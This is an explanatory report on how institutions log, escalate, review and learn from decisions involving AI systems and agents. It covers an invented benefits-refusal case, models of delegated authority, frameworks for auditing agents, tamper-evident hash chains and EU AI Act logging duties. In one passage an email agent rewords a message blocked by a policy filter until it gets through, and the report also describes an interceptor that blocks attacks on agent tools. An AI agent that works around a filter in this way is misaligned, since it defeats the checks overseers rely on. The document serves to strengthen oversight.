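# Logging, Escalation, Review and Learning from Incidents in Institutions That Use AI

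## What institutions need to see when AI takes part in decisions

Public agencies, insurers, companies and AI laboratories use AI systems to sort cases, recommend outcomes and sometimes act without waiting for a person. When a system contributes to a wrong decision, someone in the institution has to work out what happened, put it right and ideally prevent the system from repeating the mistake. How well this goes depends largely on what the institution recorded at the time and who had the power to step in. Engineers, lawyers and auditors use overlapping terms for this work, so it helps to define the main ones using one simple case.

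### A benefits claim, from score to appeal

In an invented case, a woman who has lost her warehouse job applies to a public agency for housing support. The agency uses an AI system that compares every application with payroll and tax data and scores the likelihood of undeclared income from 0 to 100. Claims below 70 go to payment. Hers scores 82, so it goes to a clerk with a red label and the words "refusal recommended". The clerk has sixty files to close that day. He spends four minutes on hers, sees two recent payments from her old employer and refuses the claim. The payments were two instalments of severance pay, which does not count as income under the agency's rules. The refusal letter states only that her income is above the limit. She appeals, and eleven weeks later an appeal officer reverses the decision.

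Britain's welfare department is testing a model that helps pick benefit claims for review, while its staff make the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

The company that built the invented system is its developer (or "provider" under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI). The agency is the deployer, the organization that uses the system in its own work. Each holds part of the evidence, and the people who handle the claim need different parts of it.

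The clerk needs to know what the score measures, which data raised it, how often it is wrong on claims like this one, and that he is free to disagree with it. If he pays the claim despite the red label, that is an override, a human decision that replaces or blocks the system's output. If he is unsure about severance pay and passes the file to a senior officer, that is escalation, which means handing a case or a warning to someone with more authority to decide, pause or stop. A clerk who notices three severance cases in one week and reports the pattern is also escalating, even if he has already closed all three files.

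The claimant needs to know that a system took part in the decision, but often she cannot find out. The OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies* reports that only four of 23 federal agencies disclosed, in the information they publish about themselves, that they used automated decision-making. Two more were probably using it without disclosing it, and the reviewers could not tell whether the other 17 were. The claimant also needs to know what data counted against her and where to object. Her objection is a contest, meaning a challenge by the person affected, whether through a complaint, an appeal or a court.

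In a review, the appeal officer examines the decision afresh and has the power to change it. She needs the original data, the score, the version of the rules in force when the decision was made, and some account of what the clerk did with them. If she has only the letter and the clerk's note, she will probably conclude that the clerk misread the income rule, and the agency will send him on a course while the system goes on scoring severance pay as wages. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) warn in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that an incomplete record can suggest that the fault lies in the wrong place.

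The manager responsible for the system needs to see how many severance cases came through, how many of them clerks paid anyway and how many refusals were overturned on appeal. A single file is of little use to her. With these figures she can close what engineers and safety specialists call a learning loop, in which findings from reviews and incidents change authorization, thresholds, staffing or training. Authorization here means the institution's statement of what a system may do, in which cases, with which access and with whose approval. The manager might stop using the system for severance claims, or keep the score and drop the words "refusal recommended".

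The wrongful refusal is an incident, an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its authorization. If the clerk had spotted the severance pay and paid the claim, the case would have been a near miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. An institution has a record of near misses only if it records overrides, and those records can be very informative. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) describes a study of more than 32,000 medical scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. Those roughly 640 overrides are a small set of records, most of which point to an error by the tool.

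### Logs, audit trails and observability

Any of these people would look in the log, a time-stamped record of events that the system writes as it runs. For this claim, the log might show that the system received the payroll data at 09:14 and returned a score of 82 two seconds later, and that user 4417 opened the file at 11:32 and set it to "refused" at 11:36.

An audit trail is more demanding because it needs linked and protected records from which another person can reconstruct an action, its context and who authorized it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, includes a checklist for such a trail. The trail starts with the legal authority for the decision and identifies who may exercise it. It then shows who created the record, who modified it and what they changed, and who made the final decision, each with the time and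 date. For confidential matters, it also shows who viewed the record. Users must not be able to alter the trail. Staff may edit the statement of reasons to make it clear to the claimant, but the full calculation stays in the trail and the claimant can ask for it.

Observability is the extent to which an institution can tell from its records what an AI system did, how its output was used and who intervened. It depends on the office's record-keeping as much as on the software. An agency that has a perfect system log but no record of the clerk's reasons can tell what the system did, but very little about how its output was used or who intervened.

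The missing part can matter legally. Under British data protection law, special safeguards apply to a significant decision about a person only if it is solely automated. The national regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (automated decision-making) that this means the decision has no meaningful human involvement. Having a person somewhere in the process is not enough to avoid the rules. The law firm Burges Salmon notes in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* that many decisions people regard as automated involve a person at some stage. The claimant's rights may therefore depend on whether the clerk exercised judgment in those four minutes, and the entry "user 4417, refused" does not show that.

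Draft guidance in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes this human involvement, which takes place during the decision, from human intervention, which the affected person can demand afterwards. The later reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and should have access to all the data the system used, and the organization should record how the reviewer carried out the review. Spot checks by management do not count as human intervention, because the affected person does not initiate them.

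### Howarth's model of delegated action

The benefits agency bought a tool to find undeclared income. A label, a queue and a shortage of time then led to refusals, although the agency never decided that the tool should refuse claims. *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems* (Howarth, 2026) offers a model for this kind of slippage, based on the difference between capability and authority. Capability is what a system can do under specified conditions, while authority concerns when, where and how that ability may shape action, and who answers for it. A system may be useful for triage but unfit to decide the case. Even if the agency's tool found nine in ten cases of undeclared income, that figure would not settle whether the tool may recommend a refusal.

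*Automated decision making* (2025), from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, requires any provision that authorizes automated decisions to identify, by position or title, a natural person with ultimate responsibility for them. This is usually the minister or someone senior in the agency. The requirement does not ensure that anyone with judgment examines each case, and Howarth worries that humans will remain formally responsible while the logic of the action passes to the machine. The concern is greater with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as browsers, databases and code, because there may be no clerk between an agent's output and the resulting action.

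Howarth sets four conditions under which an institution can delegate action and still govern it. First, the institution must limit what the system may do by defining what he calls a bounded capability envelope. The envelope specifies the class of task, context of use, stakes, permitted range of action and uses the institution expressly does not authorize, along with the evidence for deployment and the conditions that trigger a reassessment. He recommends keeping these statements in a register, in ordinary operational language. An entry such as "Orders housing claims for checking; does not recommend refusal; not for claims with severance pay" would be specific enough, whereas "Supports case review" would be too vague.

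Cases change, however, and a system that was fit to act on earlier claims may be unfit to act on the current one. Each case therefore needs a new check just before any consequential action ("execution-boundary revalidation"), in which a person or an automated process confirms that the case still falls within the limits. Triggers can include high uncertainty, an effect on a person's rights, irreversibility, an unusual case, an objection from the person affected, or a conflict between the output and what staff know. Part of the check can be automatic. In the benefits office, a few lines of code that looked for a severance entry before a refusal went out would have sent the woman's file to a senior officer.

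He requires human oversight to be competent. The overseer needs a clear role, enough knowledge of the field to recognize a mismatch, and a real ability to pause, override or escalate without being punished for slowing the work. The clerk's role was clear enough, but with sixty files to close, he had little chance to use whatever knowledge he had.

The remaining condition is observability, by which Howarth means visibility that serves escalation, review and learning. The institution should be able to see how staff used the system's outputs, when they overrode them, where uncertainty clustered and which breakdowns recurred. It should use what it learns to revise limits, thresholds and training and, where necessary, to withdraw the system's authority.

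Howarth pairs these conditions with six failure modes. The table gives his modes and controls, with examples from the invented office.

| Failure mode | How it might look in the benefits office | Howarth's main control |
|---|---|---|
| Authority creep | Clerks come to treat "refusal recommended" as the rule | Limits on what the system may do |
| Boundary drift | The system scores severance cases that nobody had in mind when the agency approved it | Renewed check at the point of action |
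| Rubber-stamp oversight | A clerk signs off sixty files a day at a few minutes each | Competent oversight |
| Silent uncertainty | The payroll match is weak, but the clerk sees only "82" | Observability for escalation and review |
| Override suppression | Clerks may pay a red-labelled claim, but doing so counts against their team's targets | Real power to intervene, with protection for those who escalate |
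| Post-incident amnesia | Appeal officers reverse severance refusals one by one and the threshold stays at 70 | Learning loop |

Howarth's paper is conceptual and has no data on how often any of the six failures occurs or whether the controls prevent them, so the model is best used as a list of places to look for problems. The failures are also not always easy to tell apart in practice. An override rate close to zero is equally consistent with a very accurate system, staff who approve its outputs without checking them, and staff who are afraid to overrule it. Finding out which would require reading a sample of files or talking to the clerks.

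Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, is more sceptical about relying on the person who reviews the final decision. He calls it an "oversight fallacy" to attach accountability to visible outcomes when the important judgments were made earlier, in the choice of objectives, data and trade-offs. He argues that many troubling outcomes come from systems that work exactly as designed, so a downstream reviewer deals with the effects and never reaches the cause. He wants institutions to set thresholds for human review, escalation protocols and automatic pauses before deployment, and to make vendors demonstrate them as a condition of the contract. His main illustration is a hypothetical city, so this too is more argument than evidence. But his point applies to the benefits claim, where somebody set the threshold at 70 and nothing in the woman's file would show who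 chose it or why.

### Why a detailed log can still fail an institution

Howarth writes that some logs are "technically rich yet institutionally poor". The agency's log could include the model version, several hundred input fields and the processing time in milliseconds. It could still omit how the system's output became the agency's decision, including whether the clerk relied on the score or merely saw it, whether he thought of asking a colleague, and whether anyone had overridden the system on a similar claim the week before.

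Part of the reason is that such facts do not record themselves. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish records from a system, which show how it actually ran, from records about it, such as risk assessments, specifications and training manuals. Santoro's missing threshold decision belongs among the latter. They also separate what software captures by itself from what a person has to enter, and reasons generally fall on the human side. In their survey of 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, 87% said their organization recorded information automatically. Asked about purposes, 74% named monitoring or improving the system's performance and 65% named verifying its operation or finding faults. Logs that people build for those purposes will suit engineers first. (The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and reported on their own workplaces,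 so the percentages are a rough guide.)

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for the gap that results when the people who build and run a system do not think to record its organizational side. They also insist that the record show what actually happened, since daily practice tends to depart from the manual. The benefits agency's manual may well require clerks to verify income independently, but the four minutes they spend on a file suggests that they don't.

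Cobbe and colleagues advise against recording everything, because doing so creates privacy risks and leaves reviewers with more than they can sift through. They ask that information be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the particular people who will judge it. The information a court can use will differ from what a claimant can use.

Staff also change their behavior when they are recorded. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 of the 100 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to data to meet their targets, then reversed them after the audit. A tamper-proof modification history would reveal those changes, but it would do little to stop every clerk from typing "agree with score" in a compulsory "reasons" box.

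In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that an official can keep formal sign-off while the practical judgment moves to the layer that selects documents and drafts the decision, much as ministers in imperial China governed by controlling what reached the throne. Niu therefore proposes that organizations log what evidence the interface showed and omitted, which options it offered, and what happened when a user dissented. The paper also compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digitized administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for growth in AI activity. Niu considers this consistent with institutions handling failures internally, but capable administrations may simply fail less, and the paper describes the comparison as only a plausibility probe.

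The benefits agency could easily fit Niu's description. If its appeal officers reverse severance refusals promptly and politely, few claimants will go to a newspaper or a court, and the agency may never count the reversals. The ICO says organizations should monitor the outcomes of human reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a problem in the system itself. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to monitor complaints data too, and to decide in advance who is responsible for acting on it. Because an automated error can repeat across a great many decisions, the Ombudsman also wants agencies to plan how they will find and correct all the affected decisions before the system goes live.

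### Five questions for any case

The benefits claim is a small, straightforward example. Failures at insurers, car companies and AI laboratories involve different technology and law, but the same five questions apply.

1. What did the institution record, about the system's output and about what people did with it?
2. Who could read the record? A log that only the developer's engineers can open is of little use to an appeal officer.
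3. What triggered escalation? It may have been a threshold set in advance, a worried employee or a journalist's phone call.
4. Who could reverse the decision, and did they have the time and information to do so?
5. What changed in the system's authorization afterwards? In the invented case the woman got her money, and the system is still scoring severance pay as wages.

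## What an AI agent's audit record must contain

An investigator in the benefits office could ask the clerk what he had done, but with an AI agent there may be nobody to ask, so the institution depends far more on the record the software made as it worked. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what that record must contain. It is a proposal by academic computer scientists, supported by some experiments, who have not yet tested the whole design on a single working system.

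Nian and colleagues' running example is a company's email agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts an email and sends it on behalf of a member of staff. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether the agent broke a rule, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues claim that most companies running agents today could not answer these questions with confidence. They call the missing property auditability, meaning that a system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to check its conduct and assign responsibility.

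### The verdict and its five parts

The design works backwards from what an auditor should be able to conclude at the end of an investigation. Nian and colleagues write this verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it occurred, and ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy π. The responsible component, or chain of components, is r, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. For the email, a complete verdict might be that the agent sent the second draft after a filter had blocked the first, that this complied with the company's approval rule, that a named employee started the task and another approved the draft, and that a valid digital signature covers the record.

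Each slot in the verdict depends on a different quality of the record. The paper calls these qualities dimensions and gives two metrics for each.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability (s) | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage (c) | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows; total length of the missing phases |
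| Policy checkability (ν) | Can anyone decide whether the action complied? | Share of policies that the record can settle; delay between a violation and its detection |
| Responsibility attribution (r) | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity (σ) | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Strength of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the record |

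The metrics come in pairs because a poor log can score well on a single metric. Suppose the agent takes four relevant actions and the log lists all four. Action coverage is then 4/4, or 1. But if an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each action (say the tool, its inputs, its result, the caller and any approval) and the log keeps only the name of the tool, record fidelity is 1/5, or 0.2. Similarly, a record that covers 90% of a run's phases may be missing one step or a thousand, so the second lifecycle metric measures the size of the gap.

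Lifecycle coverage matters in the email case because of what happened before the sending. The agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the wording and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt. If the log contains only the database query and the final email, an auditor cannot distinguish a clean run from one in which the agent reworded a forbidden message until it got through. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, print a sample log for an email agent that does keep these steps. It shows the agent generating an email, the request for human approval, a reply asking for a different event date, and the agent generating the email again. The new version would need an approval entry of its own. (The sample illustrates a design and does not come from a deployed system.)

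A log with no approval phase for an email may mean that nobody approved it or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues leave this measurement problem open, but they suggest that systems may need to write an explicit marker at the start and end of every phase.

A run counts as auditable when seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds that the deployer chooses. The other three (detection delay, average chain length and verification time) describe how good an audit will be or how many resources it will take. The paper gives no guidance on setting the thresholds, so two companies could both call their agents auditable by very different standards.

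The paper argues for five dimensions because each can fail while the other four hold. It counts timeliness under detection delay and most of interpretability under record fidelity, and it treats privacy as a constraint on how to collect evidence. It acknowledges that this argument is informal and that agents with physical bodies, for instance, may need something more.

### One email, logged with and without its approval

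Policy checkability is the least intuitive of the five, and it is where small choices about a log have the largest effect. The paper confines itself to structural policies, which are rules that a program can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Suppose the company's rule is that a member of staff must approve every customer email before the agent sends it. An invented log of the second attempt could look like this:

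```
14:02:31  draft_email   draft=2  customer=3381
14:06:48  review_draft  draft=2  reviewer=jmarsh  approval=granted
14:06:49  send_email    draft=2  customer=3381
```

A checking program finds the record that draft 2 was sent, looks for an earlier approval of the same draft, and finds one, so the verdict is "comply". If the field had contained "refused", the verdict would have been "violate". The record also needs the draft number, because otherwise the approval might be for the draft that the filter blocked.

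Now suppose that whoever designed the log left out the approval field:

```
14:02:31  draft_email   draft=2  customer=3381
14:06:48  review_draft  draft=2  reviewer=jmarsh
14:06:49  send_email    draft=2  customer=3381
```

The log has the same three events, the same times and the same reviewer. But J. Marsh may have approved the draft, refused it, or opened and closed it without deciding, and the agent may have sent it without approval. The one-second gap before the draft was sent suggests approval, and an investigator might well guess so, but the record doesn't show whether Marsh approved it. Nian and colleagues mark this outcome ⊥, for "undecidable from the record", and keep it separate from both compliance and violation.

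The paper's Proposition 1 states the general point. Let F_π be the set of fields that policy π requires, and let S_π be the steps in the run that could supply them, here the drafting, the review and the sending. If some field in F_π is missing from the record of every step in S_π, then π is undecidable, because an auditor needs every field in F_π to decide the policy and cannot recover the missing one from any of the relevant steps.

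The paper acknowledges that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from calling a field "required". But its practical consequence is easy to overlook. The company could log ten million emails in this format and be unable to show that any of them had approval. Logging more events would not help, because the fault is in the schema, the list of fields that each entry can hold. Somebody chose that list before the agent sent its first email, quite possibly without consulting the company's rules.

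An audit record needs an approval field, but the field may be filled in for one email and left blank for the next. Even an entry that reads "approval=granted" does not show that the approver read the draft. A benefits clerk who reviewed a file for only four minutes would leave the same entry as one who reviewed it carefully.

The fuller log proves that the email complied with the approval rule, but the client complained that the email disclosed information it should not have, and that complaint may still be entirely justified. Nian and colleagues say that their framework cannot handle a rule such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer", because a program cannot decide from recorded fields whether the agent followed it. A company can sometimes write a structural substitute. One of their examples forbids any external network call after the agent has accessed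 a certain class of data, unless it has sanitized the data first. A program can check that rule if the log labels the data and records the sanitizing step. The substitute will still miss some disclosures and forbid some harmless emails.

### Responsibility across a chain of agents

The component that acted is harder to find in an agent system than in a simple one, because a request may pass from a user to an agent, then to a skill (an add-on that equips an agent for a particular task), a tool and an outside service. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, B picks a third-party skill, and the skill calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records agent B's call, but not that agent A began the task or that B selected the skill during the run.

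Their metrics trace the chain backwards from whatever carried out the action to the person who originally asked for it. Suppose the true chain has five links: the tool, the skill, agent B, agent A and an employee. If the log identifies only the tool and the skill, the recovered chain is two links long, and the action doesn't count towards the share of actions with a complete chain. The count stops at the first gap, so naming the employee elsewhere in the log would not raise it. When several agents influence one another and jointly produce an outcome, the auditor has to recover part of a network instead of a chain.

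Different companies may also hold the separate records. An agent's developer has to build the logging, and the deployer has to configure and protect it. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that distributes tasks among them is usually best placed to keep the trails consistent. Nian and colleagues list two unsolved problems. One is how to capture the full chain during a run without requiring every vendor to use the same event format. The other is how several organizations could reach a joint verdict when each has only part of the trail.

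A recovered chain may still end at a piece of software. If the company learns that a faulty skill exposed the data, it still needs records from before the run to find out who allowed the agent to use that skill.

### Who approved the model behind the agent

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that covers this earlier history. It follows a language model from its training data through selection, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), evaluation and deployment to monitoring in use. Software can record much of this automatically, such as the start of a fine-tuning run or a change to the model's standing instructions. More unusually, the same chronological log includes human decisions. The entry for an approval, a waiver of a normal control or a formal statement about licensing contains its owner,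 reason, scope, any conditions and references to the supporting documents. In the benefits office, an approval entry like this could have shown who set the threshold at 70 and why.

In one of their scenarios, a bank's AI assistant answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters later tell him that the product is unsuitable for his income. A loan officer escalates his complaint. The reviewers need to know which version of the model was live when he got the advice, which instructions and settings it ran with, who had approved its release to his group of customers, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many organizations those facts are spread over code repositories, configuration files and email threads. With the proposed trail, the reviewers would find them by filtering one log by model and deployment identifiers.

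Nian and colleagues praise the trail's protection against tampering but object that it records the model's lifecycle rather than the agent's actions. It has an event type for completed deployments but none for retries, delegated tasks or sent emails. The objection is fair, but a company with an email agent would need both records. The agent's log shows that model version 4 sent the email, and the lifecycle trail shows who approved that version for customer correspondence and on what conditions. The company can link the two only if they use the same version identifiers.

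Companies can also share evidence from the lifecycle trail without disclosing all of it. A vendor that will not share its raw logs can publish a signed reference to an entry, with a few non-sensitive fields such as the model's version. The customer's auditor can then check that the entry exists and has not changed. When someone exports part of the trail, the export can also be logged as an event, which records who looked at what.

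Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program to show that the idea can work, but they did not test it in an organization. They also warn that an audit trail establishes the order of events, not their causes. If complaints rise the week after a settings change, reviewers still have to work out whether the change caused the increase.

### Hash chains and signatures

Both proposals assume that nobody has altered the record since the system wrote it. Nian and colleagues grade protection against such changes from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace, as in an ordinary database table. Level 1 storage accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

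A hash function H turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, in effect a fingerprint. The same input always gives the same output, the slightest change gives a different one, and for a good function nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share an output. If e_i is the i-th entry in the log, the system calculates

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

so that every hash takes in the new entry and the hash before it. For the three-line email log it works like this:

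1. The system starts from a fixed value, h_0. Ojewale and colleagues use the word "GENESIS".
2. When the agent writes the draft (e_1), the system calculates h_1 = H(h_0, e_1) and stores it beside the entry.
3. When J. Marsh reviews the draft (e_2), the system calculates h_2 = H(h_1, e_2).
4. When the agent sends the email (e_3), the system calculates h_3 = H(h_2, e_3), which now depends on all three entries.
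5. An auditor later repeats the calculation from h_0 and compares every result with the stored hash.

Suppose J. Marsh refused the draft, the agent sent it anyway, and a manager later changes "refused" to "granted" in e_2. The h_2 that the auditor computes will no longer match the stored one. If the manager replaces h_2 as well, the mismatch moves to h_3. To hide the change, the manager has to recalculate every hash from the altered entry to the end of the log.

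A manager who controls the entire log can rebuild the chain in moments, because the calculation involves no secret, and the false version will pass the auditor's check. An auditor can detect the change if a regulator, a customer or an outside service has kept a copy of the original h_3, a single short string, that the manager cannot alter. The rebuilt chain will end in a different value.

The same precaution deals with missing endings. Replaying the chain reveals a gap in the middle, but if the manager deletes the last entry, the remaining two still form a valid chain. The auditor will notice the deletion only if she knows from elsewhere how long the log should be or what its latest hash was. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain shows whether anyone has truncated the log, but for missing endings this is true only if she has that information.

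To create a digital signature, the system signs an entry or a hash with a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. A manager without the private key can rebuild the chain but cannot sign it. If he controls the server where the company keeps the key, he can sign the false version too, and the record will still appear to meet level 3. The protection depends on who holds the key, or on whether a copy of the signed hash was stored outside the company before he altered the record. Ojewale and colleagues suggest sending hashes to an external timestamping service, or having a neutral party run the ledger for several organizations.

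Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added after an incident protects the record from then on but cannot show whether it was altered earlier. If a company first signs its logs on the day a client complains, the signature is little evidence that the logs were intact before then.

Hashes and signatures protect the entries a system wrote, but they don't make those entries true or complete. If badly written software records "approval=granted" whenever a reviewer closes the window, the chain will preserve that false entry. If the agent sends a second email through a tool that nobody connected to the log, the chain will have no gap, because the email was never recorded. To find such omissions, an auditor has to compare the log with another source, such as the mail server's own records.

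### How far the evidence goes

Nian and colleagues report three sets of results, on the state of existing code, the overhead of keeping good records, and what an auditor can recover when records are missing. Their own group built the tools used for all three.

For the first, they scanned the source code of six well-known open-source agent projects without running it. The scanner produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. The scan did not measure whether the projects kept adequate logs. They argue that a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but the figure is at best a proxy for the quality of those records.

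The raw count of 617 findings across the six projects may also include many false alarms. When the group ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it returned 680 findings, and automatic sorting marked 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most reflected a deliberate choice about how far OpenClaw trusts its extensions. The six projects are different software, so their proportion of false alarms may differ, but only 134 of their findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The study covered no commercial systems, whose internal logs may be better or worse.

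The results on delay are more direct. Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, inspects each call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. It records the tool, the inputs, the output, the time and the decision in a signed hash chain. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would not notice the added delay.

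Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that the researchers had selected, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). These samples are small, and a real attacker would adapt to the filter. The 8.3-millisecond delay excludes the time a held call spends waiting for a person, which was over four minutes in the invented log. At the same error rate, an agent that makes 10,000 harmless calls a day would generate 120 false alarms a day, and someone would have to review the ones Aegis holds.

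The researchers also tested a way to identify which agent wrote a text when the logs are missing, for example because someone pasted the text into a report and lost the information about its origin. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that only someone with the right key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a separate test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21 to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods tested.

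The technique could help a company find out which agent wrote the paragraph with the client's details, if the company had set up the hidden pattern beforehand. It could not repair an altered log or show whether J. Marsh approved the email. Later analysis cannot recover a field that was never in the record and left no trace in the text.

To make such differences visible to buyers, the paper proposes an Auditability Card, a short disclosure with one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. It includes a partial card for Aegis as an example. According to the card, Aegis has the strongest grade of integrity but only partial information about which agent or person started a task, and it has no way to recover missing logs.

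### A common format that is still unfinished

A company that buys agents from three vendors will find it hard to follow a task from one agent to another if each vendor names its log fields differently. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, is working on this problem. Its basic unit is the span, a record of a single operation. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, notes that the older conventions had spans for web requests and database queries but none for calling an agent.

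OpenTelemetry's newer *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define operations for creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool. The record of an invocation can include the agent's name and version, a conversation identifier, the model requested and the model that responded. Those fields would help connect an email to the right entry in a lifecycle trail. The messages themselves are recorded only if a company switches on their collection. It may have good reasons not to, since messages often contain personal data, but then its standard trace will include how many tokens the email agent used and not what the agent wrote to the client.

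The conventions are also still changing. Their official status is "Development", and the old documentation page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now only directs readers to a separate repository. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) dates the move to June 2026 and says the repository had no official release as of 21 August. A company that builds its audit trail on these fields today should expect to rename some of them.

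Nian and colleagues argue that such monitoring is not enough. They use "observability" more narrowly than Howarth does, to mean the tools engineers use to trace and display a system's behavior. A dashboard of prompts and tool names can omit approvals, the category of data involved and the caller's identity. Of the earlier approaches they surveyed, only two protected the record from tampering at all. A shared vocabulary makes a good audit trail easier to build, but someone still has to decide which company rules the record must have fields to check, and the vocabulary doesn't prevent a manager from editing the stored data.

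A log with every input and parameter is sensitive enough to need its own protection. If an agent sends an email for an employee, she probably wants only a plain list of what it did in her name.

### Blocking or auditing

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the money would be better spent on stopping harmful actions before they happen, if software can do that. Even a perfect, signed record of the mistake does little for a client whose details went to the wrong person.

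Nian and colleagues agree that blocking matters a great deal, but reply that a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. If a person overrules a block, the company needs to know who. They add that blocking and recording need not compete, because Aegis checks the call and writes the protected record in the same few milliseconds. This check, which has three possible outcomes, also resembles the one Howarth wants just before any consequential action, and the outcome "held for a reviewer" is the point of escalation.

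This answer is stronger on cost than on priorities. If a company can afford to build only one thing this year, and its agent can delete data or send payments, it would be right to start with the block. But a block enforces only the rules that somebody has already written. The email passed the company's approval rule and still disclosed too much. The company needs the record to study actions that its controls allowed and discover that it needs a rule about customer data.

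The framework does not cover what happens after the auditor reaches a verdict. None of the six questions on the Auditability Card covers who may read the log, who can suspend the agent, or what the company does when it finds a violation. A company could meet every requirement on the card, find every week that the agent had sent emails J. Marsh refused, and still let it send email.

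## Logging and explanation duties in the EU AI Act

Under the design by Nian and colleagues, a company decides for itself how complete its records must be and what to do about a violation. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, turns some of those choices into legal duties. Most of the duties discussed here apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and decisions on public benefits, and Annex I covers AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

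If the invented housing agency were in an EU country, its scoring tool would fall under Annex III, because it helps a public authority decide who receives an essential benefit. The developer could not rely on the exemption for systems that perform only a preparatory task, because that exemption never covers systems that profile people, and this one scores applicants on how likely they are to have hidden income.

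### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, took effect and amended the Act. It postpones the rules on logging, human oversight and log retention to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Parliament and Council said the main reason was that technical standards were late and national authorities were set up late.

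The rules on post-market monitoring, serious incidents and explanations are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to provisions without a date of their own. A person refused a benefit would probably still fail if they demanded an explanation under the Act today. The right to an explanation is formally in force, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems has been postponed.

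Systems on the market before the start date are also exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers later copies of the same model. A bank could buy an unchanged credit-scoring tool in 2029 and have none of these duties if the developer lawfully sold the first copy in November 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

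### What the system must record

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the developer monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. These purposes are concerns of product safety law, and they do not include explaining a decision to the person it affected.

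Article 12 specifies minimum log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that searches a crowd for a wanted person's face. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for a benefits tool, so its developer could plausibly satisfy the wording with a log that contains the score of 82 but not the name of the clerk who acted on it. Article 12 also does not require hash chains or any other protection against alteration.

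The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises developers to decide what data to log based on the system's purpose and their risk assessment. This is sensible, but the log can then omit data relevant to risks the assessment missed. For example, if the assessment didn't consider severance pay, developers will have had no reason to log the type of each payment.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* applies a criticism like Howarth's to Article 12. It argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. A court might accept that a deployer cannot monitor a tool without fuller records, but Article 12 does not explicitly require them.

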